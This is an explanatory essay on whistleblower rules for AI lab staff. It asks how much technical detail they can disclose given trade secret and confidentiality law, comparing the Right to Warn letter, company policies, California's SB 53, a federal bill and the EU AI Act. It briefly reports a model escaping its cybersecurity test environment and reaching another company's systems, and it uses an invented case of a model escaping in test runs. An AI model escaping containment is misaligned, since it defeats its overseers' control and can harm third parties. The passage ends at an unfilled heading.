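# Trade Secrets and Confidential Technical Material in AI Whistleblower Rules

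## What a safety report contains and what the law keeps secret

Whistleblower law usually forbids employers to punish employees for reporting wrongdoing or danger at their organisation. Contract law and trade secret law largely determine which facts and documents employees may hand over with the report. For staff at AI developers, this is often the harder problem, because the evidence of a danger tends to be in unpublished test results, internal messages or the model itself, and developers keep nearly all of that secret.

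*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is an open letter from thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have only weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. Broad confidentiality agreements allowed the signatories to raise concerns only with the companies themselves, which might be failing to act on them. Ordinary whistleblower protection was little help, they argued, because it centres on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

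*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the United States has no single whistleblower statute. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger only when they come from government employees. Protections for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, require a violation of law. The paper's test case is a recent incident in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body could not have counted on protection for the warning itself, apart from any question about documents attached to it.

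### How much a report can carry

An employee can warn of a leaking test environment and give away almost nothing, or can hand over the whole model. Take an invented engineer at an invented developer who notices, some weeks before an escape of that kind, that the sealed environment does not hold. Her report could contain:

1. The bare concern: the environment where the company tests this model's hacking ability is not secure, and the model could get out.
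2. A fact, such as a test score and its date: on 4 May the model reached the open internet in 3 of 40 runs.
3. An internal memo, in which a manager acknowledges the result of 4 May and decides to carry on testing.
4. The test method, with the prompts the testers used and the outputs the model gave, including the flaw it found in the environment.
5. Source code or model weights: the software of the test environment, or the files of the model itself.

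Only step 1 is strictly a concern, meaning a statement that something is dangerous or unlawful without the technical facts that show it. Steps 2 and above are technical detail, meaning the non-public facts, documents, test results, code or model files that support the concern.

An official who receives only the engineer's concern has nothing to check it against. If the official asks the company, it can answer that its environment is fine. If the report also gives a score and a date, the official can ask for the results of 4 May, and a vague answer is no longer enough. The memo is evidence that the company knew about the flaw and went ahead anyway, which may matter more to an investigator than the flaw itself. If the report includes the test method, an outside expert can repeat the test.

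What step 5 adds depends on the case. An investigator could use the environment's source code, which might contain the flaw, but the weights would add almost nothing to a report about a leaky environment. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53 (text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has all the weights can run the model, so taking them out of the building creates a separate danger. SB 53 lists unauthorised exfiltration of weights that results in death or injury among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state.

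The scale ranks reports roughly by how much of the company's technology they disclose, not by how much they hurt the company. A memo can do far more damage to a company's reputation than code that few people will ever read. The categories overlap, since a memo may quote ten lines of code, and a single score for an unreleased model may be useful to a rival. Detail also makes the reporter easier to identify. If forty colleagues share the engineer's worry but only three have seen the results of 4 May, citing those results narrows the possible reporters to three.

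The risk to a trade secret also depends on who receives the report. An internal report goes to someone inside the company, an external report to an authority, and a public disclosure to the press or the public. If the engineer shows the memo to a director, no secret has left the company. If she sends it to an authority, the information can stay secret as long as the officials keep it confidential. Publication ends the secrecy permanently, which is the main reason rules that readily allow reports to regulators can strictly limit disclosure to newspapers.

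### Trade secrets and confidential information

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer's recipe for selecting and mixing its training data would be a typical example, since rivals could save months of work if they had it and the company lets only a small team see it. Confidential information is a much wider category, covering any non-public company information that a contract or policy forbids an employee to share. It includes the training recipe and, if the contract is broad enough, the office seating plan.

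The gap between the two matters most for material that embarrasses a company without describing its products. *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, a commentary by Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, gives the example of a company whose internal discussions openly show how little it cares whether its AI systems make fair decisions. Under a broad confidentiality clause, an employee cannot repeat this outside the company, although it reveals nothing about how the technology works. The manager's memo at step 3 is similar. The company would rather nobody read it, but knowing about the decision to continue testing would not help a competitor build anything. The memo is confidential, but it is hard to call it a trade secret unless it also describes the technology.

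Saunders defines trade secrets a little differently. He groups them with other intellectual property, and defines both as information about internal systems that another organisation could use to replicate them, reducing the company's competitive advantage. He treats information about safety systems that give no such advantage as merely confidential. This is a signatory's working definition, not a statutory one, and a company's lawyers would push for a broader one. A set of test prompts does not help anyone rebuild the model, but it costs money to write and rivals need one too. So the test method at step 4 could well be a trade secret under the general definition but arguably not under Saunders's.

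Any rule with a trade secret exception (a clause that withdraws whistleblower protection from employees who break trade secret confidentiality) is somewhat unpredictable for employees. A company can label anything a trade secret, but the label doesn't determine whether it legally is one. A court would decide that only after a lawsuit, and the engineer has to choose what to attach to a report before then.

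A duty of confidentiality usually comes from an agreement the employee signed. Trade secret law applies even without a written agreement, so cancelling the agreement does not remove trade secret protection.

Some contracts go further than either category and restrict opinions. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, and as Saunders notes, it can cover statements that are true and reveal nothing private. An employee can therefore breach one at step 1, by raising a concern without any technical detail. According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who later signed the 2024 letter, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, shares he had already earned, by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The dispute did not depend on a trade secret, though companies may defend their exit agreements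 as protection for their technology.

### What a rule can do for the employee

Whistleblower protection can take several separate forms. Protection from retaliation prohibits dismissing or otherwise punishing an employee for making a report. A contract override makes a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable to the extent that it would block the report. Immunity means the employee cannot be held liable in court for disclosing the information.

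If the engineer sends the test method to a government authority, the company could dismiss her, sue her for breaking her non-disclosure agreement, or sue her under trade secret law. A rule that only forbids retaliation would protect her job, but the company might still be able to sue her on either ground. She could argue that the lawsuit is itself retaliation, and a judge might agree, but she would be making that argument as a defendant and paying for a lawyer.

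If the rule instead only overrides the contract, the employer loses its claim under the non-disclosure agreement but keeps its trade secret claim, which never depended on the agreement. It can also fire the whistleblower, since employers in nearly every American state can dismiss a worker without giving a reason. If the rule only grants immunity, she would win both lawsuits but could still lose her job.

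Former employees can no longer be fired, but the agreement they signed, the equity that may depend on it, and the prospect of a lawsuit still hold them back. A ban on retaliation that covered only the terms of a current job would not have helped Kokotajlo.

A ban on retaliation also depends on proof of why the employer acted. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, a few weeks after she had opposed a product launch and warned about risks to children. OpenAI denied any link between her warnings and the dismissal, and the three commentators think almost nobody could prove one. Their account illustrates how hard retaliation is to prove and does not establish that it occurred. Contract overrides and immunity avoid this difficulty because a court need only decide whether the rule covers the disclosure, whatever the employer's motives were.

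American financial law also developed its whistleblower protections in stages. According to the same commentators, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the Enron collapse, but rules aimed at the tactics companies used to buy silence came only after the 2008 crisis, through the Dodd-Frank Act and later rulemaking by the Securities and Exchange Commission. American federal law already grants a limited immunity for disclosing trade secrets, independent of any AI statute.

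### The four texts

The four texts that bear on the engineer's choice differ greatly in legal force. The letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, dated 4 June 2024, asks AI companies to commit to four principles, but it does not bind companies that have not adopted them. The European Union's *AI Act* of 2024 is a regulation, so it is directly binding in every member state. Its Article 87 applies the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 to reports of infringements of the Act. California's SB 53 is a statute, enacted on 29 September 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, and its whistleblower section covers certain employees of the developers of the largest models. The U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced with five colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025. As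 of December 2026 it has not been enacted, so employees cannot rely on it.

The bill has had more attention than most. House members introduced a companion bill on the same day. *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in the American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, lists one Republican and six Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Twenty-two organisations wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats. It was still pending on 5 November, when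 Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) appeared. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still pressing for additions to the defense bill at the start of December. The whistleblower bill will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress begins in January.

Congress could displace parts of SB 53, California's frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a House package on AI would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law, according to the office of Lori Trahan, the package's co-author. By late November, Trahan was reworking the section on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report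 summarised by Lau and colleagues. How much of SB 53 would survive depends on which version, if any, passes.

If an employee reports only a concern, without technical detail, the company has little to object to on grounds of secrecy. The difficulty begins at step 2, where it matters whether each of the four texts protects the technical detail in a report or only the underlying concern.

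## The Right to Warn principles: concerns may be voiced, trade secrets stay protected

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asks companies to let employees voice concerns to almost anyone, including the public. Its signatories accept that companies may still protect their trade secrets. They ask for more when every other route has failed, but the wording leaves unclear whether trade secrets would still be protected in those cases.

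Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers, endorsed the letter. The signatories disclosed no technical detail. They described risks in general terms, from deeper inequality to the loss of control of autonomous systems, and pointed out that AI companies had themselves acknowledged these risks.

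Ordinary whistleblower law centres on illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model without adequate safeguards may not be breaking any law. The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that special corporate governance structures won't change that. They said current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments supervise them effectively. This argument is somewhat weaker now than in June 2024, because California and the EU have since begun to regulate the largest developers. But the signatories' list of risks is still much longer than the list of things either law prohibits.

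### What each principle frees

Saunders sorts the four principles by the type of information each would let people share. He presents them as a direction for laws and company policies, with details still to be settled. The last column of this table is based on his commentary.

| Principle | What the company promises | Who may hear the concern | Information freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No gagging of criticism | It will not use agreements that ban risk-related criticism, or punish such criticism through vested equity | Anyone | Public information, and opinions that reveal nothing confidential |
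| 2. Anonymous reporting | It will provide a verifiably anonymous process | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | Confidential information related to a concern |
| 3. Open criticism | It will support a culture in which staff can raise concerns | The same three, and the public | Confidential information related to a concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
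| 4. Last resort | It will not retaliate once other processes have failed | The public | All confidential information related to a concern |

Principle 1 lets people disclose very little information. A former employee could call the company reckless, but could not support that claim with anything learned on the job. The principle is useful because it removes agreements that forbid even that criticism.

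Principle 2 covers trade secrets too. Saunders counts them as one kind of confidential information and makes no exception for them here, so the engineer with the leaking test environment could send her test method, or even source code, through the anonymous process. The secrets would stay protected because the independent organisation would have a duty to keep what it receives confidential. The company could not give it an incentive to bury a problem. Ideally, the organisation would have enough standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several confidential concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

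His good example is an imaginary company, AICorp, where one anonymous report goes simultaneously to every board member, a relevant regulator and a government body with technical expertise. In a bad version, AICorp runs a phone line to a single board member, who can tell who is calling and can keep embarrassing reports quiet. Employees can also abuse the process, for example by using the form to describe intellectual property unrelated to any concern, hoping that somebody will leak it. The test for principle 2 is whether the material bears on a concern, however secret it is.

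Principle 3 allows employees to raise concerns publicly but not to disclose trade secrets. In Saunders's example of a company following the principle, AICorp invites staff once a month to post about how work on their safety systems is going, including what is going badly, and they may share technical details of unfinished work. The company breaks the principle if it quietly reprimands everyone who posts something negative, or if it fires an employee for a critical research paper that uses only public information. The principle does not protect an employee who uses the monthly posts to complain about her manager, because her complaint is not about the systems.

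The letter's exclusion covers more than trade secrets. Staff may speak "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". A company normally owns the copyright in the memos its managers write, so under this wording it could object to publication of the memo about the 4 May result even if the memo contains no trade secret. Saunders avoids the problem by defining intellectual property as information that would help a rival copy the system, but a company that adopted the letter would not have to adopt his definition. The letter also doesn't specify who decides what "appropriately" means, and in practice the company would decide first.

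### Where open criticism ends and the last resort begins

Principle 4 covers "risk-related confidential information" that employees share publicly after other processes have failed. It does not mention trade secrets, and that omission can be read in two ways.

On a narrow reading, the trade secret exclusion in principle 3 also applies to principle 4. Employees may state a concern publicly under principle 3 and support it with confidential material such as the memo under principle 4, but they may never make trade secrets public. A company could fairly argue that the signatories, who had protected trade secrets one paragraph earlier, would have said so if they meant to withdraw that protection.

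Saunders reads principle 4 broadly, as covering trade secrets. If principle 3 already allows an employee to publish other confidential information, trade secrets are the only category left for principle 4 to add. His reading also avoids a conflict between the two principles. In principle 4 the signatories accept that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should take concerns there first. If this applied to every concern, it would rule out the monthly posts that Saunders praises under principle 3. The conflict disappears if it applies only to material that principle 3 does not already allow employees to publish. This fits his example of bad conduct, in which an employee ignores a working process and posts a rant that includes information about intellectual property.

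The main question is whether principle 3 lets employees disclose confidential details or only voice their concerns. Its wording, that employees may "raise risk-related concerns", slightly favours the narrow reading, while the structure of the four principles favours Saunders's reading. Saunders signed the letter, but he called his commentary his own perspective, and a company could accept the letter without accepting his interpretation.

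Even on the broad reading, an employee could not publish whatever she liked. The signatories wrote that any report "should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily". If the engineer goes to a newspaper, she could say that the model reached the open internet in 3 of 40 runs. The prompts that led it there would add nothing for most readers and might help someone repeat the escape. Releasing the model weights would be unnecessary whatever the company had done, because they add almost nothing to her case.

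In Saunders's good example, AICorp's policy gives the company 30 days to answer a report. An employee waits, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter while disclosing as little confidential information as possible. This case is easy because the company never replied. If the company replies on day 29 that it has considered the matter and disagrees, the employee may think the process has failed, while the company will think it has worked. The letter has no test for deciding which is right. Saunders suggests only that companies shouldn't retaliate against people who publicly claim a process failed, since companies have an incentive to design processes that keep everything quiet.

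Under Principle 4, companies promise only not to retaliate. The signatories did not ask them to give up their right to sue over trade secrets.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

By the time the letter appeared, OpenAI had already conceded much of principle 1. It had threatened other people's equity besides Kokotajlo's, and the news site Vox had published leaked documents showing how hard the company pressed departing employees to sign. On 18 May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he was "embarrassed" by the possibility of taking back vested equity and said the company would change the agreement, according to TechRepublic. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement agreements, VentureBeat reported. Saunders thought this left a gap, because OpenAI had not said whether it might still bar critics from ever selling their equity, which would make their shares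 worth little.

The dispute then moved from criticism to confidential information. On 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), about a formal complaint against OpenAI. They asked the agency to enforce its rules against non-disclosure agreements that discourage people from going to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter alleged at least four violations. According to Whistleblower Network News, it alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The letter also said the agreements made staff waive their right to the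 financial rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

The consent requirement is the most serious of these allegations for employees who want to disclose technical detail. An employee who has to ask permission before sending a test result to a regulator gives up her anonymity and lets the company refuse. If confidential information is defined broadly, she would need permission even to raise a concern without technical detail. The complainants' claims about OpenAI's agreements worried Senator Grassley, who later sponsored the federal AI bill. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to government regulators.

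### What company policies now allow

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one. OpenAI (2026) now tells staff that they are always free to report concerns to outside authorities, including regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the California attorney general, without notifying the company first. If the 2024 allegation about prior consent was accurate, this is a complete reversal.

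The freedom to speak is clearest for raising concerns. OpenAI's policy also lists types of misconduct, including leaks to the media, exfiltration of internal information, and taking documents outside the company's IT systems "unless protected by law". When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) said it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, citing the implications of its technology for national security. Its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures".

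Both exceptions depend on what the law protects. If the engineer worked at OpenAI, the policy would make clear that she may tell the attorney general about the leaking environment. She could copy the memo to a personal drive and attach it only if a statute protected her in doing so, and she would have to find that out herself because the policy doesn't specify it.

OpenAI's policy mentions protection for public disclosure, such as going to the press, only in an appendix for staff in the EU, where the law allows it in limited circumstances. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked companies whether their policies protect disclosure to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. In the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI nevertheless answered "full", but added a note that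 mentions only government agencies. It also said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure but exempt internal reports and reports to regulators. It no longer uses non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides agree not to criticise each other.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. Two of its scores, each out of ten, bear directly on confidential material. One is for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. The other is for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent.

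| Developer | Public whistleblowing policy (July 2026) | Agreements cannot block safety reports | Disclosure to the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 9 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | None of its own; Google's code of conduct is public | 9 | 10 |
| Meta | Its code of conduct mentions one that outsiders cannot retrieve | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | No | 0 | 0 |
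| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | 0 | 0 |

The institute gives zero wherever it finds no information, so a zero can mean that a company is silent or that it refuses. Google DeepMind's ten depends on what Google told the institute about policies that outsiders can't read. At least one score looks wrong. OpenAI gets zero for anonymous reporting with two-way communication, although its January policy says that investigators can write back to reporters through its anonymous Integrity Line.

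In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, which helps explain its high score for agreements. The whistleblowing policy it published in December 2025 is narrower than OpenAI's. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing dangerous capabilities, and leaves other misconduct to policies that the company had not made public. Reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if the report is about the officer. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it protects reports to a competent regulator, but did not claim to protect any other outside disclosure. The Future of Life Institute found that Meta's written policies were reasonable but that the company undermined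 them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a practice principle 1 was meant to stop.

No published policy creates the process described in principle 2. OpenAI's Integrity Line is anonymous, but the company's own compliance team runs it and decides whether to raise a safety concern with senior management or a board committee. No copy goes automatically to a regulator or an independent organisation. This matters because internal reporting carries its own risks. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. About 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021 also began internally, so some of that 95% reflects where most people start.

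Company policies are also a weak source of rights. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates a legally enforceable right only if its text says so and the employment contract does not cancel it. The standard at-will clause probably does cancel it. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's new policy beyond what statutes already guarantee. In a preliminary review, it judged that the new policy significantly or partially addressed eight of the thirteen recommendations it had sent OpenAI on the old one.

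Juliette Powell, who teaches the ethics of AI at New York University, told TechRepublic in 2024 that big technology companies were very unlikely to agree to terms like the letter's and enforce them. Companies have gone further than that on reports to regulators, partly because laws such as SB 53 now require it, but they have moved least on technical detail. Drew reports in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did endorse SB 53 in September 2025. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* considers executives right to fear that staff could release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing". As Saunders reads it, Principle 4 comes close to allowing what they fear, but only when the disclosure is relevant and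 necessary and other channels have failed. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to add a similar last resort to the federal bill.

### Asking without disclosing

Some employees need advice before they have anything to report. The engineer may not know whether 3 escapes in 40 runs is alarming or normal for such tests, and she hesitates to ask the colleagues who could tell her. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts about a concern anonymously, over a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. AIWI says the insider and the service choose the experts together.

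The engineer would have to leave out the score, the date and the name of the model. She could ask how an outside specialist would judge a sealed test environment that a model had sometimes escaped. The answer might tell her whether the worry is worth pursuing and what evidence a regulator would want. But the expert can judge only her description, and a question general enough to protect the company's secrets may be too general to answer well. Saunders's independent organisation would receive the confidential material itself and could check it. Third Opinion avoids the legal risk of receiving that material, so the employee still has to decide what to attach to a report.

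## The EU rule: trade secrets may be disclosed where needed to reveal a breach

Under EU law, the engineer with the leaking test environment could give her employer's trade secrets to an authority if she had reasonable grounds to believe that she was reporting a breach of a law the rule covers and that the secrets were necessary to reveal it. The company could not then lawfully dismiss her for the disclosure or win damages from her. Many of the dangers that worried the Right to Warn signatories involve no such breach, so the rule would not protect someone who disclosed trade secrets to report them. The engineer could safely attach only the technical detail that she had reasonable grounds to think was needed to reveal the breach.

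Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, is a single sentence that applies the European Union's existing whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), to people who report infringements of the Act. Legislators adopted the Directive five years before the AI Act for fields such as public procurement, food safety and nuclear safety. A directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own laws, so employees usually rely on their country's version, for which the Directive sets the minimum standard.

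The Directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, unpaid trainees and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. It also protects people who have left, which matters in the AI industry, where exit agreements have put former employees' equity at risk.

### How Article 21 works

Under Article 21(2), people who report in accordance with the Directive "shall not incur liability of any kind" for the disclosure itself, and they count as not having broken any contractual or statutory restriction on disclosing information. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, this includes civil, criminal, administrative and employment-related liability. The immunity applies only if the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe that disclosing the information was necessary for revealing a breach.

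Under Article 21(3), reporters are not liable for acquiring the information unless they committed a "self-standing criminal offence" in the process. According to the recitals, employees may copy documents they can lawfully read, or take them off the premises, even if their contract makes the documents company property. They also keep their immunity if they read a colleague's emails or open files they don't normally use, though this may break company rules. National criminal law governs the liability of employees who hack or physically trespass to get the information.

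For staff in the EU, these examples largely settle a question that OpenAI's whistleblowing policy left open. The Directive protects the engineer if she copies the memo about the 4 May result to a personal drive in order to report it. Protection for copying source code is less certain, because taking it from a server she had no permission to enter might count as hacking. She could be prosecuted for the unauthorised access and still have a defence if the company sued her over the disclosure.

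That defence comes from Article 21(7), which covers lawsuits, including claims for breach of copyright, breach of secrecy and disclosure of trade secrets. A reporter who is sued can rely on her report to have the case dismissed if she meets the necessity condition. Covering copyright closes a gap left by the Right to Warn letter, because a company can't use its copyright in managers' memos against a reporter who needed a memo to reveal a breach.

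Article 21(7) also ties the rule to ordinary trade secret law. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, lets companies sue people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose their secrets. Under its Article 3(2), a disclosure is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it, and Article 21(7) places a qualifying whistleblower's disclosure in that category. This may also help people who receive the secret. The Trade Secrets Directive makes it unlawful to knowingly obtain a secret from someone who is disclosing it unlawfully, but that rule would not apply to a journalist whose source qualifies.

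If the company sues anyway, the legislators intended it to have to prove that the reporter did not meet the conditions. They put this in a recital, which guides courts but does not bind them as an article does. For retaliation, Article 21(5) itself shifts the burden of proof. Once the engineer shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the company must prove it had justified grounds. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to prove why it dismissed its safety executive in January 2026, if her warnings qualified as reports.

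The Directive therefore protects whistleblowers from retaliation, overrides contractual limits on reporting and grants immunity from liability. Under Article 24, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive these rights. Member states must also penalise companies that bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers.

### Which details pass the necessity condition

The legislators did not define "necessary", but they excluded "superfluous information" that a person reveals without reasonable grounds for thinking it necessary. Article 21(4) leaves liability for unnecessary acts to ordinary law. On the most natural reading, courts should apply the condition to each piece of information separately. If the engineer sends fifteen files and four are irrelevant to the breach, the company could pursue her over those four, but she would keep her immunity for the other eleven. A trade secret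 exception can be harsher, because an employee who sends one wrong attachment might lose her whistleblower protection altogether.

Suppose the 4 May result is one row in a spreadsheet, and another tab lists the proportions in which the company mixes its training data. The row helps show that the environment leaks. No official needs the other tab to understand the problem, so the engineer should delete it before she sends the file.

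A secret's value is irrelevant to this test. The company might lose far more from disclosure of its test method than of its office seating plan, but the test method could be necessary to reveal a breach and the seating plan almost never would be. Necessity also depends on the breach. If the company failed to act on a known risk, the manager's memo is probably the engineer's most important document. If it tested the model carelessly, the prompts and outputs matter more, because an expert needs them to judge the testing.

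"Necessary" probably means necessary for the recipient to see and verify the breach, though this leaves national courts plenty of room to disagree about particular documents. A company could argue more strictly that, because the Directive protects people who report reasonable suspicions without positive evidence, the bare concern already reveals the breach and every attachment is unnecessary. But this reading conflicts with other parts of the text. Article 16(4) limits what authorities may do with trade secrets they receive in reports, which would be odd if no report could properly contain any. The recitals on copying documents would have little purpose. Authorities also have to assess whether a reporter's allegations are accurate, so they need something to check.

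Reporting in stages makes the judgment easier. The engineer could start with the concern, the score and the date, and mention that she also has the test method. Authorities must designate staff who stay in contact with reporters and ask for more information where necessary. If an official asked for the test method, she would then have much better grounds for believing it necessary. But reporting in stages takes time, which she may not have if the model could escape next week or the company might delete the records.

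### Which breaches count

The Directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules the Directive covers. A company that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose can therefore commit a breach. The engineer may also report breaches that are very likely to occur and attempts to conceal breaches.

A frontier lab employee could report a breach of Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. These are roughly risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. If the engineer's company already sells such a model in the EU, knows that it escaped in 3 of 40 runs and carries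 on as before, she could report that the company is not mitigating a risk it has found.

The company might answthat an escape in a laboratory is far from a systemic risk. She would not have to win that argument to keep her protection. Article 6 requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope, so a reasonable mistake on either point would not disqualify her. Her motives don't matter either, so she would still be protected if she reported a real breach partly because she disliked her manager.

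Whether the company has released the model could matter more. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced in AGORA, exempts research, testing and development activity before a provider places a model on the market. A test environment that fails to contain an unreleased model therefore might not breach the Act, even though an escape at this stage could do as much damage as one after release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this probably refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, and the engineer's model got out by accident.

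She would still have two arguments. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale, which suggests that the duty to mitigate them can apply before release. She could also argue that the company was very likely to release the model without dealing with the risk, which would make this a report of a future breach. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is certain to succeed.

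Other dangers break no rule on any reading. An employee may believe that her company is rushing to build systems nobody will know how to control, and that its safety team is far too small. Unless she can connect this to a legal duty, the Directive does not protect her, and the necessity condition does not apply. Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive offers a partial fallback. It protects people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" in order to protect the general public interest, and misconduct can include lawful behaviour. But Article 5 is a defence only against a trade secret claim. The company could still dismiss her, subject to ordinary employment law, or sue her for breaking her non-disclosure agreement.

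### What has applied since 2 August 2026

The Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches only since 2 August 2026. When the European Commission launched the AI Office's reporting tool in late November 2025, it warned that employees who broke non-disclosure agreements by reporting such breaches had no legal protection against retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, noted that some reports were protected before then through EU rules on product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. An employee who reports to the AI Office gets the same protection as one who goes to a national authority, because Article 6(4) extends the Directive to reports made to EU bodies.

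Shortly before that date, the EU postponed a large part of the AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 87 still applies from 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus kept that general start date and amended no article between 77 and 95. It also left unchanged the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55, which have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

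The postponement still reduces what some employees can report. Suppose an employee of a company that sells software for screening job applications finds that nobody has assessed the software's risks. Under the original timetable, the missing assessment could have been a breach of the AI Act from August 2026. Now the company has until December 2027, so the employee would have to show that a breach was very likely to occur by then, or rely on another law, such as data protection law. If she had not heard about the postponement, her protection would depend on whether her mistake was reasonable. The Omnibus changes almost nothing for the frontier lab engineer, because her report concerns a general-purpose model.

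### Classified and privileged material

The Directive does not affect the protection of classified information, however clearly that information shows a breach, and the immunity in Article 21(2) is expressly subject to this limit. The limit can matter in practice because AI developers work with governments. Suppose the engineer's company tests its model's hacking ability under a contract with a defence ministry, and the ministry classifies the results. The Directive would then not protect her for disclosing the same fact, the 3 escapes in 40 runs.

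The Directive also excludes information covered by legal professional privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. If the company asked its lawyers whether it had to stop testing after 4 May, the engineer could not rely on the Directive to disclose their advice. The engineer could still report the test result, since a fact does not become privileged when someone later discusses it with a lawyer. But companies have an incentive to run awkward investigations through their legal department, and an employee may find it hard to tell which of the resulting documents are privileged.

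### When the engineer may go public

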